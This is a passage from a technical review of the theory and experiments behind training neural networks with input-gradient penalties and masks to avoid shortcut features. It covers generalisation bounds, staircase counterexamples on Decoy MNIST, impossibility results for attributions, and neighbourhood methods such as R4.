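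The stars and moons example falls between these cases. Shape and position are always equal in the training images, so v lies at 45 or 135 degrees to the shape axis. Requiring the weights to point exactly along that axis gives a factor of 0.35, which is half of cos 45°. The factor is halved because the constraint excludes models that label stars as moons. The prior is mainly useful for choosing shape over position, but that choice matters only for images that never occur in this distribution.

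### Networks with one hidden layer

The theorem for neural networks covers functions of the form

h(x) = Σj wj · max(0, uj · x)

with m hidden units, vectors uj of length 1, and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most B. The prior is again a reference model h′ of the same form, and the gradient of h must be within τ of the gradient of h′. Without the constraint, a standard bound on the complexity is 2BC/√n. With it, Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound of 3τmC/√n.

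The new bound is lower only if τ is less than 2B/(3m), which is two thirds of the average output weight when the weights reach their total limit B. For B = 10 and m = 100, τ must be below 0.067.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to see why the theorem holds. The gradient of w·max(0, u·x) is w·u on one side of a boundary through the origin and zero on the other. If u and u′ point in different directions that are not opposite, the boundaries of h and h′ cut the input space into four regions:

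- Where both units are on, the gradients differ by w·u − w′·u′.
- Where only the unit of h is on, they differ by w·u.
- Where only the unit of h′ is on, they differ by −w′·u′.
- Where both are off, they are equal.

If every region contains data, the second and third regions force both |w| and |w′| to be at most τ. (If u and u′ are opposite, only those two regions exist, and the same bounds hold.) If u equals u′, the first region requires only that w and w′ differ by at most τ. So when the reference unit's weight is larger than τ in absolute value, the model's boundary must match the reference boundary exactly, and its weight can differ from the reference weight by at most τ. This leaves very little freedom to fit random signs.

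The same reasoning applies to each unit of a larger network. Every unit either shares a boundary with a unit of h′ and has nearly the same weight, or has a weight of at most τ. The sharper form of the bound is (2m + q)τC/√n, where q is the number of reference units with weights below τ. When q is 0, the constraint helps whenever τ is below B/m, which is 0.1 in the example.

The proof depends on the constraint holding almost everywhere, and Pukdee and colleagues make φ infinite wherever the gradients differ by more than τ. This excludes some harmless models. Suppose w and w′ are both 1, u and u′ are 0.01 radians apart, and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. The two networks' outputs then differ by at most 1% of the input's length. But in two wedges between the boundaries, which contain 0.3% of the inputs, one gradient has length 1 and the other is zero. The constraint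 therefore excludes this model for any τ below 1, although the average difference between the gradients is only 0.008.

Twenty random annotations would miss both wedges 94% of the time, so training on them could not reliably enforce the theorem's condition. The formula for ε doesn't help either, because it assumes that φ has an upper limit. Pukdee and colleagues leave constraints on the average difference between gradients to future work.

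The requirement that every region contain data is hard to meet for larger networks. Two networks with 10 hidden units each can divide the inputs into about a million regions (2²⁰). The proof uses the regions in which one unit is on and all the others are off. Such regions exist for every unit if the input has many more dimensions than the network has hidden units, and Gaussian inputs fall in each of them with positive probability, which is enough for the theorem. But if the 20 boundaries are at right angles to one another, that probability is only about one in a million per region. Data confined to a small part of the input space, such as photographs, may leave many regions empty.

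The theorem also requires a complete reference gradient. Masks fix some entries of the gradient and leave the others free, so the theorem does not cover masks.

### When annotations apply to new inputs

When the constraint is a sign, a range or another rule with a formula, the only uncertainty is whether a model that satisfies it on a sample also satisfies it elsewhere. The slack ε allows for violations elsewhere, but it is often larger than necessary. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so one exact annotation is enough, yet Pukdee and colleagues' general argument still gives a complexity of up to π/(2√k). With 20 annotations, that term alone allows a slack of 0.70 radians, or 40 degrees.

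Hand-drawn masks don't follow a formula. If the gradients permitted at different inputs are unrelated, one can define φ as zero at every input without an annotation. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the constraint still shrinks the hypothesis class, but the bound shows no benefit when inputs vary continuously. The finite set of annotated inputs then has probability zero, so the average of φ is zero for every model and H(τ) is the whole of H.

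In the remaining case, some rule links the permitted sets, but nobody can write it down. People who outline the backgrounds of many photographs presumably follow such a rule. Pukdee and colleagues assume that the resulting functions φ(h, ·) belong to a known class, such as those that small neural networks can approximate. The complexity of that class then replaces Rk(G) in ε. Simpler rules need a less complex class and so fewer annotations. For example, "the background is always the outer third of the image" would be easier to learn than "the background is whatever is not an animal".

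Learning to satisfy a gradient constraint can take as much data as learning the task. Pukdee and colleagues analyze a related constraint, which requires a model's outputs to be close to those of an unknown reference function. In this case, the complexity that determines ε is at most twice the sum of the complexities of the hypothesis class and the class containing the reference. The constraint still saves labels, but it requires annotations. This is worthwhile if annotations are easy to obtain, as when a segmentation model draws the masks, but less clearly so if people have to draw them.

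### Recovering a network from exact gradients

An exact gradient contains much more information than a label. The networks in the theorem have no offsets, so each active unit contributes wj·(uj · x) to the output, and h(x) equals ∇h(x) · x. The gradient at x therefore determines the correct output at x. In 100 dimensions, the gradient provides as much information as a label plus 99 more numbers.

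A few well-chosen gradients can reveal the whole network, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They wanted to know whether a company that publishes gradient explanations gives away its model. For a linear model, one gradient is enough. For a ReLU network with m hidden units and no offsets, their algorithm has two stages:

1. Pick a random line through the input space. The gradient stays constant along the line except where a unit switches on or off. A binary search finds each switch, and the difference between the gradients on its two sides is wj·uj or −wj·uj.
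2. Evaluate the network at 2m further inputs and solve a system of linear equations to find the missing signs.

The number of queries grows as m log m, regardless of the number of input features. Recovering the network from its outputs alone takes a number of queries that grows at least as fast as m times the number of features. The proof assumes that the vectors uj are linearly independent.

Milli and colleagues could choose their inputs. Pukdee and colleagues analyse the same problem for random inputs, and their method needs a gradient from each of the 2^m on/off combinations of the m hidden units. If all combinations are equally likely, a 95% chance of seeing every one requires about 10,000 random gradients for 10 hidden units and about 18 million for 20. When the prior comes from a teacher network, one can query it at chosen inputs and avoid needing most of these gradients, but this isn't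 possible when the prior comes from a person annotating a random sample of photographs.

### Experiments with exact, noisy and approximate gradients

Pukdee and colleagues tested their projection algorithm on artificial regression tasks with 100 features. The target was a randomly initialised model from the same class as the one they trained. Training used 1,000 unlabelled inputs and 20 inputs with the target's exact gradient. They compared the algorithm against training on labels alone, an ordinary gradient penalty, and self-training, which uses the unlabelled inputs but no gradients.

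With linear models, both methods that used gradients had much lower error than the other two. This was inevitable because an exact gradient gives all the weights and leaves only the offset to learn.

With networks of 10 hidden units, the projection algorithm was clearly the best when labels were few. With enough labels, self-training matched it, as expected from the theory. The projection algorithm also came closest to the target's gradients on new inputs. The ordinary penalty was less accurate there because the constraint it enforced at the 20 annotated inputs did not carry over well to others. In a further comparison, the penalty beat training on labels alone only with enough annotated inputs.

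When Pukdee and colleagues added a lot of noise to the gradients, the ordinary penalty did poorly, but the projection algorithm still beat self-training when labels were scarce. They also compared noisy gradients with noisy outputs of the target. With few labels, an ordinary penalty on either one beat training on labels alone. With more labels, the penalty on noisy outputs stopped helping and sometimes hurt, while the penalty on slightly noisy gradients did not hurt.

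The projection algorithm's advantage shrank as the number of features grew. The linear theorem implies the opposite, since its factor falls from 0.23 to 0.10 as the number of dimensions rises from 100 to 10,000. But the theorem assumes the constraint is known, while in the experiment the model had to learn it from 20 gradients. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that gradient information is harder to incorporate when the gradient has more entries.

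The tests on real text used YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, with 500 unlabelled texts and 150 texts with approximate gradients from keyword rules, and results were averaged over 40 runs. The projection algorithm also beat self-training in most settings, so the unlabelled texts alone don't explain its lead. The approximate gradients covered only two feature dimensions and were not those of any ideal classifier. This makes the result better evidence for practical use than the results on artificial tasks, where each annotation supplied 100 exact numbers about the answer. None of these experiments changed the distribution between training and testing, so they don't test whether the method reduces reliance on shortcuts.

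### Later results on rates

Later theory has mostly come from physics-informed machine learning, where the prior is a differential equation that the target should obey. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) studies training that minimises the sum of squared error, a roughness penalty and a penalty for violating a linear differential equation. Its worked example has one feature and the prior that the derivative is zero, which is a mask on that feature.

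If the prior is true, the target is a constant, and the expected squared error falls as 1/n with n labels, apart from logarithmic factors. If the prior is false, the error falls as n^(−2/3) times the size of the true derivative. This is the usual rate for functions of this smoothness, so a false prior need not make the estimate much worse, and a nearly true one still lowers the error by a constant factor. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10 times as many labels at the first rate and about 32 times as many at the second. In a simulation with up to 10,000 examples, Doumèche and colleagues measured exponents of −1.02 for a constant target and −0.77 for the target 1 + 0.1|x|.

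The false prior does no lasting harm because its penalty weight shrinks as the number of labels grows. A hard constraint would leave a permanent bias. The best weight depends on how false the prior is. Since this is unknown in practice, Doumèche and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by a method such as cross-validation. Such a method suits a prior meant to save labels, but not one meant to exclude a shortcut.

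Doumèche and colleagues enforce the prior over the whole domain, so their result does not show how many individual gradients are necessary. Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, for n noisy labels and k noisy observations of derivatives. Without derivatives, their bound on the root mean squared error falls as n^(−1/4). With enough observations of the full gradient, it falls as n^(−1/2), the rate for estimating a single number, because the labels then only have to determine a constant.

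The bound reaches the faster rate only if the number of gradients, k, is at least about n², where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, that means at least about 10,000 gradients, and less smooth functions need more. Below this threshold, extra gradients improve the bound slowly. For a function of two variables with the smoothness used in one of Brogat-Motte and colleagues' simulations, halving the bound with gradients alone takes 65,536 times as many gradients. In that simulation, the error leveled off as gradients were added, but at similar values of k regardless of the number of labels, so the formula is at best a rough guide to the threshold. The paper leaves open whether its rates are the best possible and what happens when the prior is wrong.

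Fisher, Li and colleagues (*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, 2025) found that training on gradients can make predictions worse even when the gradients are exact. They studied random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts only the output weights. For each example, training used the target's value and its derivative along one or more random directions. They calculated the test error when the numbers of input features, hidden units and examples are all very large. Parts of the calculation rest on a method from statistical physics that lacks a full proof, but its results agreed closely with simulations.

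Such a model's prediction error peaks when it has just enough hidden units to fit its training data exactly. With labels alone, this happens when there are as many units as examples. Adding one derivative per example doubles this number, because each derivative acts like another data point. A model with 2,000 units and 1,000 examples, which is well past the peak when trained on labels alone, is therefore exactly at the peak when it also trains on derivatives. Training on derivatives mostly helped models with few units relative to their data. In large models, it did not improve predictions of the function and sometimes made them worse. In models slightly larger than their data required, it could even worsen predictions of new derivatives.

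Fisher and colleagues found that, when measuring a derivative takes as much effort as obtaining a label, large models predicted the function best if all the effort went into labels. Their results may understate how much gradients can help ordinary networks. In the limit they study, a random feature model can learn only the linear part of its target, and derivatives along random directions give little information about which features matter. Czarnecki and colleagues trained the hidden weights as well, and their networks did better with gradients on most functions of two variables.

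## How models with the required gradients can still behave differently

A few exact gradients can identify a whole network if the hypothesis class is small enough. In a larger class, a function can have every required gradient and still depend fully on a feature that the prior rules out. One input is enough for an example:

f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

The function f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) has derivative 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number n, yet f(n) = n. Its graph is a staircase that climbs by 1 between neighbouring whole numbers and levels off at each of them. If x takes only whole values in the training data, a penalty on the gradient is zero at every training input, even though the output equals x.

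### A staircase for Decoy MNIST

The grey squares in Decoy MNIST's training images have only ten shades, spaced 25 brightness levels apart. The corners are otherwise almost always black, so the sum of the corner pixels reveals the shade. The network that Ross and colleagues trained, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, is large enough to use the shade without a gradient penalty.

Eighteen units in the first layer can turn the sum into a staircase s that equals the digit y at each of the ten shades and is flat around each one. Each of the nine steps needs one unit to start the slope and another to end it. One unit in the second layer passes s on, and the output for class k is c(2ks − k²). Since 2ks − k² equals s² − (s − k)², this output is largest for k = y. With a large c, the network would classify the training images almost perfectly using only the square, and its input gradient would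 be zero on every masked pixel. On test images with random shades, it would be right about one time in ten.

The network that Ross and colleagues trained did not do this, as its 96% test accuracy shows. But the loss alone does not explain why, because the staircase network also fits the labels and satisfies the masks.

### How much curvature a staircase needs

A staircase has to bend, so a limit on curvature restricts it. Suppose a function of one feature is flat at 0 and at d, and its second derivative stays between −b and b. Starting from zero at the left end, the slope at x can be at most bx. Counting back from the right end, it can be at most b(d − x). The smaller of these limits forms a triangle with base d and height bd/2, and its area is the largest possible rise:

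|f(d) − f(0)| ≤ bd²/4

A rise of 1 between neighbouring whole numbers therefore needs a curvature of at least 4. The table compares three staircases with a straight line. The parabolic staircase needs only this minimum, bending upwards with a curvature of 4 for half of each step and downwards with the same curvature for the other half. The notched line climbs at a nearly constant slope and flattens only within 0.01 of each whole number.

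| Function | Slope at whole numbers | Largest slope | Largest curvature | Total change of slope per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sine staircase | 0 | 2 | 6.28 | 4 |
| Parabolic staircase | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Notched line | 0 | 1.01 | 101 | 2.02 |

If black is 0 and white is 1, neighboring shades in Decoy MNIST are 0.098 apart. A step of height 1 between two neighboring shades requires a curvature of at least 416. If a model's curvature stays below 10, its output could change by at most 0.024 per step, or 0.22 over all nine steps.

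This calculation assumes annotated inputs that differ only in the masked feature. Decoy MNIST has no such pairs, because no training image appears with two different shades. With a single annotated input, the slope need not return to zero at the far end, and changing the masked feature by r can change the output by up to br²/2. For the full range of shades and a curvature of 10, this limit is 3.9 instead of 0.22.

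### When a gradient is informative

Günther and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They consider someone who knows that a model f belongs to a class F, sees its prediction at an input x0, and then receives an explanation of that prediction. Before the explanation, f could be any function in F with the observed prediction at x0. Afterwards, f must also be a function with the given explanation at x0.

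The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of n inputs, some function in the first set makes predictions that no function in the second set can match. An explanation method is informative for F if this condition holds for every f in F and almost every x0 once n is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if the condition never holds for any n.

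Gradients are informative for linear functions, because the value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But suppose F contains all differentiable functions that stay within a distance ε of some linear function. Gradients are then fully uninformative, however small ε is, because changing a linear function by less than ε can give it any gradient at x0.

The main theorem on gradients assumes that the inputs come from a closed, bounded region and have a positive density there.

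| Class of functions | Gradients are |
|---|---|
| All differentiable functions | fully uninformative |
| Continuously differentiable functions whose gradient is shorter than α everywhere | fully uninformative |
| All polynomials | fully uninformative |
| Functions whose gradient is shorter than α and changes by at most β per unit of distance | informative |
| Polynomials with limited degree and coefficients | informative |

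For differentiable functions, the proof starts with a random sample of inputs and any function g that has the right value at x0. With probability 1, x0 is not in the sample, so some small ball around x0 contains no sampled inputs. The proof replaces g with f near the centre of this ball and joins the two smoothly further out within the ball. The resulting function has f's gradient at x0 and g's predictions on the whole sample.

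A limit on the size of the gradient doesn't prevent this. One can add a ripple to g that has the required slope at x0 and is so low and narrow that it changes nothing outside the ball. Günther and colleagues use a sine ripple, whose slope swings equally far in the opposite direction and can exceed the limit α. A ripple that changes quickly at x0 and returns slowly avoids this, so the result still holds. The notched line works similarly, and its largest slope is only 1% above the straight line's.

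A limit β on how fast the gradient changes rules out narrow ripples. Within a distance r of x0, the output can then differ from the linear approximation by at most βr²/2. If the slope in some direction is 1 and β is 4, the output must stay above f(x0) for a distance of 0.5 in that direction. If β is 1,000, this is guaranteed only for a distance of 0.002. Gradients are informative in both cases, because the definition requires only that they rule something out. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

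They also show that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the boundaries of the pieces are known. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but their boundaries depend on the weights, and a large network can have a very small piece around an input.

### Many explanations instead of one

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for gradients hold for any finite number of explanations, not just one. This makes the results relevant to training with a gradient penalty, which uses many annotated inputs. The proof puts a separate ball around each explained input and alters the function inside each ball.

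For masks, this means that any differentiable model g that uses a shortcut has a counterpart that satisfies the masks. One can build it by flattening g in the masked directions around each annotated input, without changing g's value at that input. The counterpart has zero gradients on the masked features at all annotated inputs, and it makes the same predictions as g on those inputs and on a random test set. This is true even with a million annotations. The newer result extends what Czarnecki and colleagues proved about finitely many points by showing that the gradients need not affect predictions on a test sample.

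An uninformative explanation also leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so it cannot tighten error bounds like those of Pukdee and colleagues. They obtained their gains for linear models and small networks.

The theorem is about what someone could rule out with certainty, so a function with a separate ripple at each of a million inputs counts as much as a straight line, even if training would almost never produce the rippled function. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to find arguments that rule out functions with high probability.

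### Attributions that add up to the prediction

Integrated gradients would detect the staircase, because with a baseline of 0 they give x a score of f(n) − f(0) = n at every whole number n. But the function sin(2πx)/(2π) is zero at every whole number, so its integrated gradients are zero there too, even though its slope is 1. A constraint on integrated gradients would therefore miss this sensitivity, which the input gradient measures.

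Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this failure is general for attributions with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

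Integrated gradients have both properties under mild conditions on the model. SHAP has them too. This popular method averages the effect of fixing a feature's value over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by up to δ from its current value. The user must decide between two possibilities, for example that the output stays constant or that it rises, using only the attribution. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values more than δ away. It also assumes that the model class can combine any behaviour within δ with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Large ReLU networks can do this when the behaviour within δ is also piecewise linear.

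Under these assumptions, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a test recognises every model of the first kind with probability at least p, its guaranteed success rate on the second kind is at most 1 − p.

The proof shows that any local behaviour is compatible with any attribution. Suppose a model f has one feature, whose current value is 0 and whose baseline is the single value 1. Completeness makes the attribution equal to f(0) − f(1). A function can be flat around 0 and fall by 1 before the baseline, which gives an attribution of 1. Another can rise around 0 and return to its starting value by the baseline, which gives an attribution of 0. The behaviour near 0 and the value at 1 are independent, so the attribution does not determine the slope at 0.

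The theorem does not cover plain input gradients, which are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes to the feature are small enough. They state this for a single size of change across a whole class of models, but the size in their proof depends on the individual model. Staircases with ever narrower steps show that no single size works for all differentiable functions.

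One suggestion is to evaluate the model directly at many changed inputs. If the slope is at most 1, five random evaluations have a 92% chance of detecting that changing one feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01. A limit on the slope is sufficient here because the evaluations cover the whole interval instead of one point. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

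### Does training choose such functions?

The functions in the proofs are constructed specifically to defeat the explanation, whereas training starts from random weights and gradually reduces the loss. If architecture, weight decay and the optimiser all favour smooth functions, zero gradients at the annotated inputs may restrict a trained network much more than the theorems suggest. The Decoy MNIST result supports this argument, since training did not produce the staircase network.

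A network's architecture only partly prevents such staircases. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the output at most once along a straight line through the input space. Each step takes two bends, so the nine steps between ten shades need at least 18 units. This rules out long staircases in small networks, but not a ten-shade staircase in the network of Ross and colleagues.

For weight decay, the preference has an exact form in a simple case. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and no limit on the number of units. They measured the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the offsets, and proved that the lowest cost of representing a function f is

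max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total amount by which the slope changes, including sudden changes at kinks. The result holds for any loss that depends only on the function, so the loss can include a gradient penalty.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, the target equals the input, and the slope must be zero at every input. Between neighbouring inputs, the slope of an exact fit has to rise from 0 to at least 1 and fall back to 0, so over the nine steps it changes by a total of at least 18. With a weight decay of 0.01, this adds about 0.18 to the loss. A constant output adds no such penalty but has a mean squared error of 8.25, so the staircase-shaped exact fit has a much lower loss.

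With 10,001 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 9, an exact fit needs 10,000 steps, which add at least 200 to the loss. A constant function then has a lower loss than any other function that is flat at all the inputs. Weight decay can therefore prevent staircases when the shortcut varies continuously and many of its values are annotated. It is much less effective when the shortcut has ten levels, no matter how many images show them.

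Weight decay also doesn't limit curvature at any one point, because it penalizes a sharp bend no more than a gradual one with the same total change of slope. The notched line has by far the highest curvature in the table of staircases, yet its penalty is about half that of the two smoother ones. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) extends the analysis to several inputs, where the penalty has a more complicated formula. All functions with enough integrable derivatives still have a finite penalty, so weight decay penalizes them more but doesn't exclude them.

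### What the optimiser favours

Gradient descent cannot settle at every minimum of the loss. If the loss has second derivative c in some direction of parameter space, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηc. The distance grows if c is greater than 2/η, so large steps rule out sharp minima. Sharpness here describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, and showing what it implies for changes to the input takes further work.

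For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) finds that larger training steps lead to smoother functions, in the sense that a weighted integral of the second derivative has a tighter upper bound. It also gives an example of a function that such networks cannot stably approximate at any fixed step size.

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) connects the two kinds of derivative through the first layer. Because that layer multiplies the inputs by weights, a network insensitive to its weights also tends to be insensitive to its inputs. The paper derives limits on the size of the input gradient at and around the training inputs. But these limits are not enough to make the gradient informative, as the notched line shows. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning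 Algorithms* (2022), it is often hard to establish what a preference for flat minima implies about the learned function.

These guarantees also weaken as the number of features grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that the worst-case error of stable solutions falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) with n examples and d features. At that rate, halving the error takes 45 times as much data with 10 features and more than a quadrillion times as much with 100. In high dimensions, a unit can be active on very few training inputs and have large weights without making the minimum sharp. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". In one of their experiments, training with large steps gave a mean squared error of about 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it.

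Such units could also help a network satisfy a gradient penalty. A unit whose boundary passes very close to an annotated input can change the gradient there considerably while barely changing the output.

### Evidence from trained networks

Some trained networks have sharp bends near their training inputs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined image classifiers trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The classifiers' loss curved so sharply around data points that the gradient no longer pointed towards changes that would fool the model, an effect called gradient masking. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that defences that minimise the gradient at the training points also produce sharp curvature nearby, which makes the linear approximation meaningless.

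By contrast, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) found no gradient masking in networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient of the loss, including networks trained on the large image collection ImageNet. It estimated the gradient from the change in the loss over a small step instead of differentiating twice. This may have helped prevent masking, because flattening the loss over a distance much shorter than the step would hardly lower the penalty. All three papers concern small changes to any pixel, so they don't show what happens when a mask covers only a shortcut.

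Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well attributions describe ordinarily trained networks. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions correctly indicated the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Gradients sometimes did much better than chance on the five tabular datasets, but all the methods, including gradients, were close to chance on the three image datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks for tabular data were simpler. Because a single pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier, the test may understate how well gradients describe sensitivity to a whole patch.

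### What a precise version of the reply would need

The reply would be precise if a theorem limited how fast the masked gradient entries of a trained network can change between annotated inputs. The limit would have to follow from known quantities, such as the step size, the weight decay and the number of annotations, and be low enough to matter. For example, to keep the change between neighbouring shades in Decoy MNIST below 0.1, the curvature along the brightness of the square must stay below about 42.

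The theorem would also need to include the gradient penalty in the training loss, because the penalty is lower for functions that flatten out at annotated inputs. The result of Savarese and colleagues allows for the penalty, but it covers only one input and one hidden layer, and it describes the best solution, which training may not reach. The stability results describe solutions that gradient descent can reach, but for a loss without the penalty.

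A weaker, probabilistic theorem could be enough. It would show that few of the networks that training tends to produce have zero gradients at many random annotated inputs but still rely heavily on the masked feature elsewhere. Unlike in the theorem of Günther and colleagues, the number of annotations would matter, because each additional annotation would make such a network less likely.

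## Constraining gradients over a neighbourhood

A staircase function satisfies a gradient penalty because it is flat at the annotated inputs, the only places where the penalty applies. The most direct fix is to require small masked gradients throughout a region around each training input, so that the penalty also applies to the steep parts of the staircase.

### What a limit over a region guarantees

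Let x be a training input and let δ be a change to its masked features only. As before, the gradients along the line from x to x + δ add up to the change in the output. Only their masked entries contribute, because δ is zero everywhere else. Suppose these entries form a vector of length at most D at every point within a distance e of x. If δ is no longer than e, then

|h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ D·e

The mean value argument needs no limit on curvature, and it holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks because their output is still the integral of their slope. If the region is a box in which each masked feature can move by up to e, the output can change by at most e times the largest sum, anywhere in the box, of the absolute values of the gradient's masked entries.

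The sine staircase has a slope of zero at every whole number and 2 halfway between them. A penalty equal to the largest squared slope within 0.5 of each whole number is therefore 4 for the staircase and 1 for a straight line. No function that rises by 1 between consecutive whole numbers can have a penalty below 1, because its slope must be at least 1 somewhere between them. But if the penalty covered only points within 0.1 of each whole number, a function could avoid it completely by staying flat there and climbing in between.

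The region must therefore be large enough to cover every value the shortcut can take. In Decoy MNIST, the shades of the training squares span 0.88, and each image appears with only one shade. For an image with the brightest square, the box needs e = 0.88 to cover every shade, and half the 0.098 gap between neighbouring shades is not enough. The guarantee applies only inside the regions, so a new image outside all of them could still have a large masked gradient.

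### Bounding the output instead of the gradient

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that a gradient penalty at the training inputs works only with strong weight decay. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data in which the vertical coordinate should not matter. With the penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, and strong weight decay straightened it.

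Their theoretical example is a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function to data. Its length scale sets how far each data point's influence reaches. They require the derivative with respect to the shortcut x2 to be zero at every training point, and conclude that the fitted function still varies with x2 unless the length scale is large. Their theorem omits constants that depend on the data and can be zero, so it does not give a strict lower limit on the variation. For a single training point with target y, the fitted function at a distance d along x2 is y·exp(−d²/(2θ²)), where θ is the length scale. Moving x2 by 1 from the training point therefore lowers the output by 39% if θ is 1 and by 0.5% if θ is 10. In a neural network, nobody can set a length scale for the shortcut alone, and weight decay flattens the response to core features as well as to the shortcut.

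Heo and colleagues therefore constrain the output directly. They train on the ordinary loss plus the highest loss that any change to the masked features within a box can cause. For the Gaussian process, they bound the remaining effect of x2 by a multiple of the largest distance along x2 from any input to the nearest input where training has made the loss small.

Finding the highest loss exactly is too slow, so the paper tests three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise on the masked features. The second takes seven gradient steps towards an input with higher loss, as in adversarial attacks. The third, interval bound propagation, computes an upper limit on the loss. It starts with a range for each masked feature and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Training then reduces the loss computed from the lowest score for the correct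 class and the highest scores for the others.

The upper limit can be far too high. Consider

h(x) = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)

with x1 = 3 and x2 anywhere between −1 and 1. The output is always 6. But each unit ranges from 2 to 4, so interval bound propagation gives a range of 4 to 8, because it ignores the fact that one unit falls whenever the other rises. This slack tends to build up over the layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four.

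Random noise has a different weakness, which is that it constrains the model less when there are many masked features. Suppose D masked features equal the target exactly, and one core feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that if training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each masked feature, a linear model gives the core feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this is 0.91 for one masked feature but only 0.025 for 392, which is half the pixels of an MNIST image. The noise averages out over many features, so the model can rely on their mean. The gradient penalty has the same weakness because, for a linear model with squared error, it is equivalent to adding noise. A search for the worst change does better in this example because it can move all the masked features in the same direction.

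Heo and colleagues tested the methods on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and switches sides at random. Accuracy on the worst digit class was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with a gradient penalty, 51.4% with the adversarial search and 47.6% with intervals. Adding the gradient penalty to either the adversarial search or intervals raised this accuracy to at least 95%.

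The gradient lengths may explain why the combination worked so well. Under the gradient penalty, the masked gradient had a median length of 0.0023, but this was 0.26 times the length of the unmasked gradient, so the penalty had flattened the whole model. Interval training gave a much lower ratio, 0.05, but left a masked gradient of 6.7. These accuracies may be higher than people would get in practice, because the researchers chose the settings on validation images whose decoys did not match their labels, and people who rely on masks often have no such images.

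### Certified limits on gradients

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) extended interval bounds from outputs to gradients. The method first computes a range for every unit in a forward pass, then a range for every derivative in a backward pass. In the example above, both units are certainly on when x1 is 3, so the derivative with respect to x2 is exactly 1 − 1 = 0. When x1 is 0.5, either unit may be on or off, so the derivative's range widens to [−1, 1]. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes.

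To prevent anyone from changing a model's explanation by slightly altering the input, training penalises the width of each gradient entry's range over the neighbourhood of an input. This pushes the model towards being linear within each neighbourhood. A narrow range keeps the gradient steady but not necessarily small. For instance, a linear model that used only a shortcut would have ranges of zero width.

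Because Wicker and colleagues let all features vary, the penalty also discourages useful nonlinear responses. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the radius, and on blood cell images it fell by 20%. The method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, two common kinds of layer, and its bounds are too loose for networks as large as VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier.

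### The R4 objective

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* combines certified gradients with masks in a method called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". For each training example, it minimises

loss(x, y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇h(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask appears twice, so only masked features move and only their gradients count. The model remains free to respond sharply to core features.

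R4 has three versions, which approximate the maximum differently:

- Rand-R4 samples random changes to the masked features and uses the worst one.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change by gradient steps.
- Cert-R4 computes an upper limit with the interval method of Wicker and colleagues.

Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 can miss the true maximum and so underestimate it, whereas Cert-R4 overestimates it.

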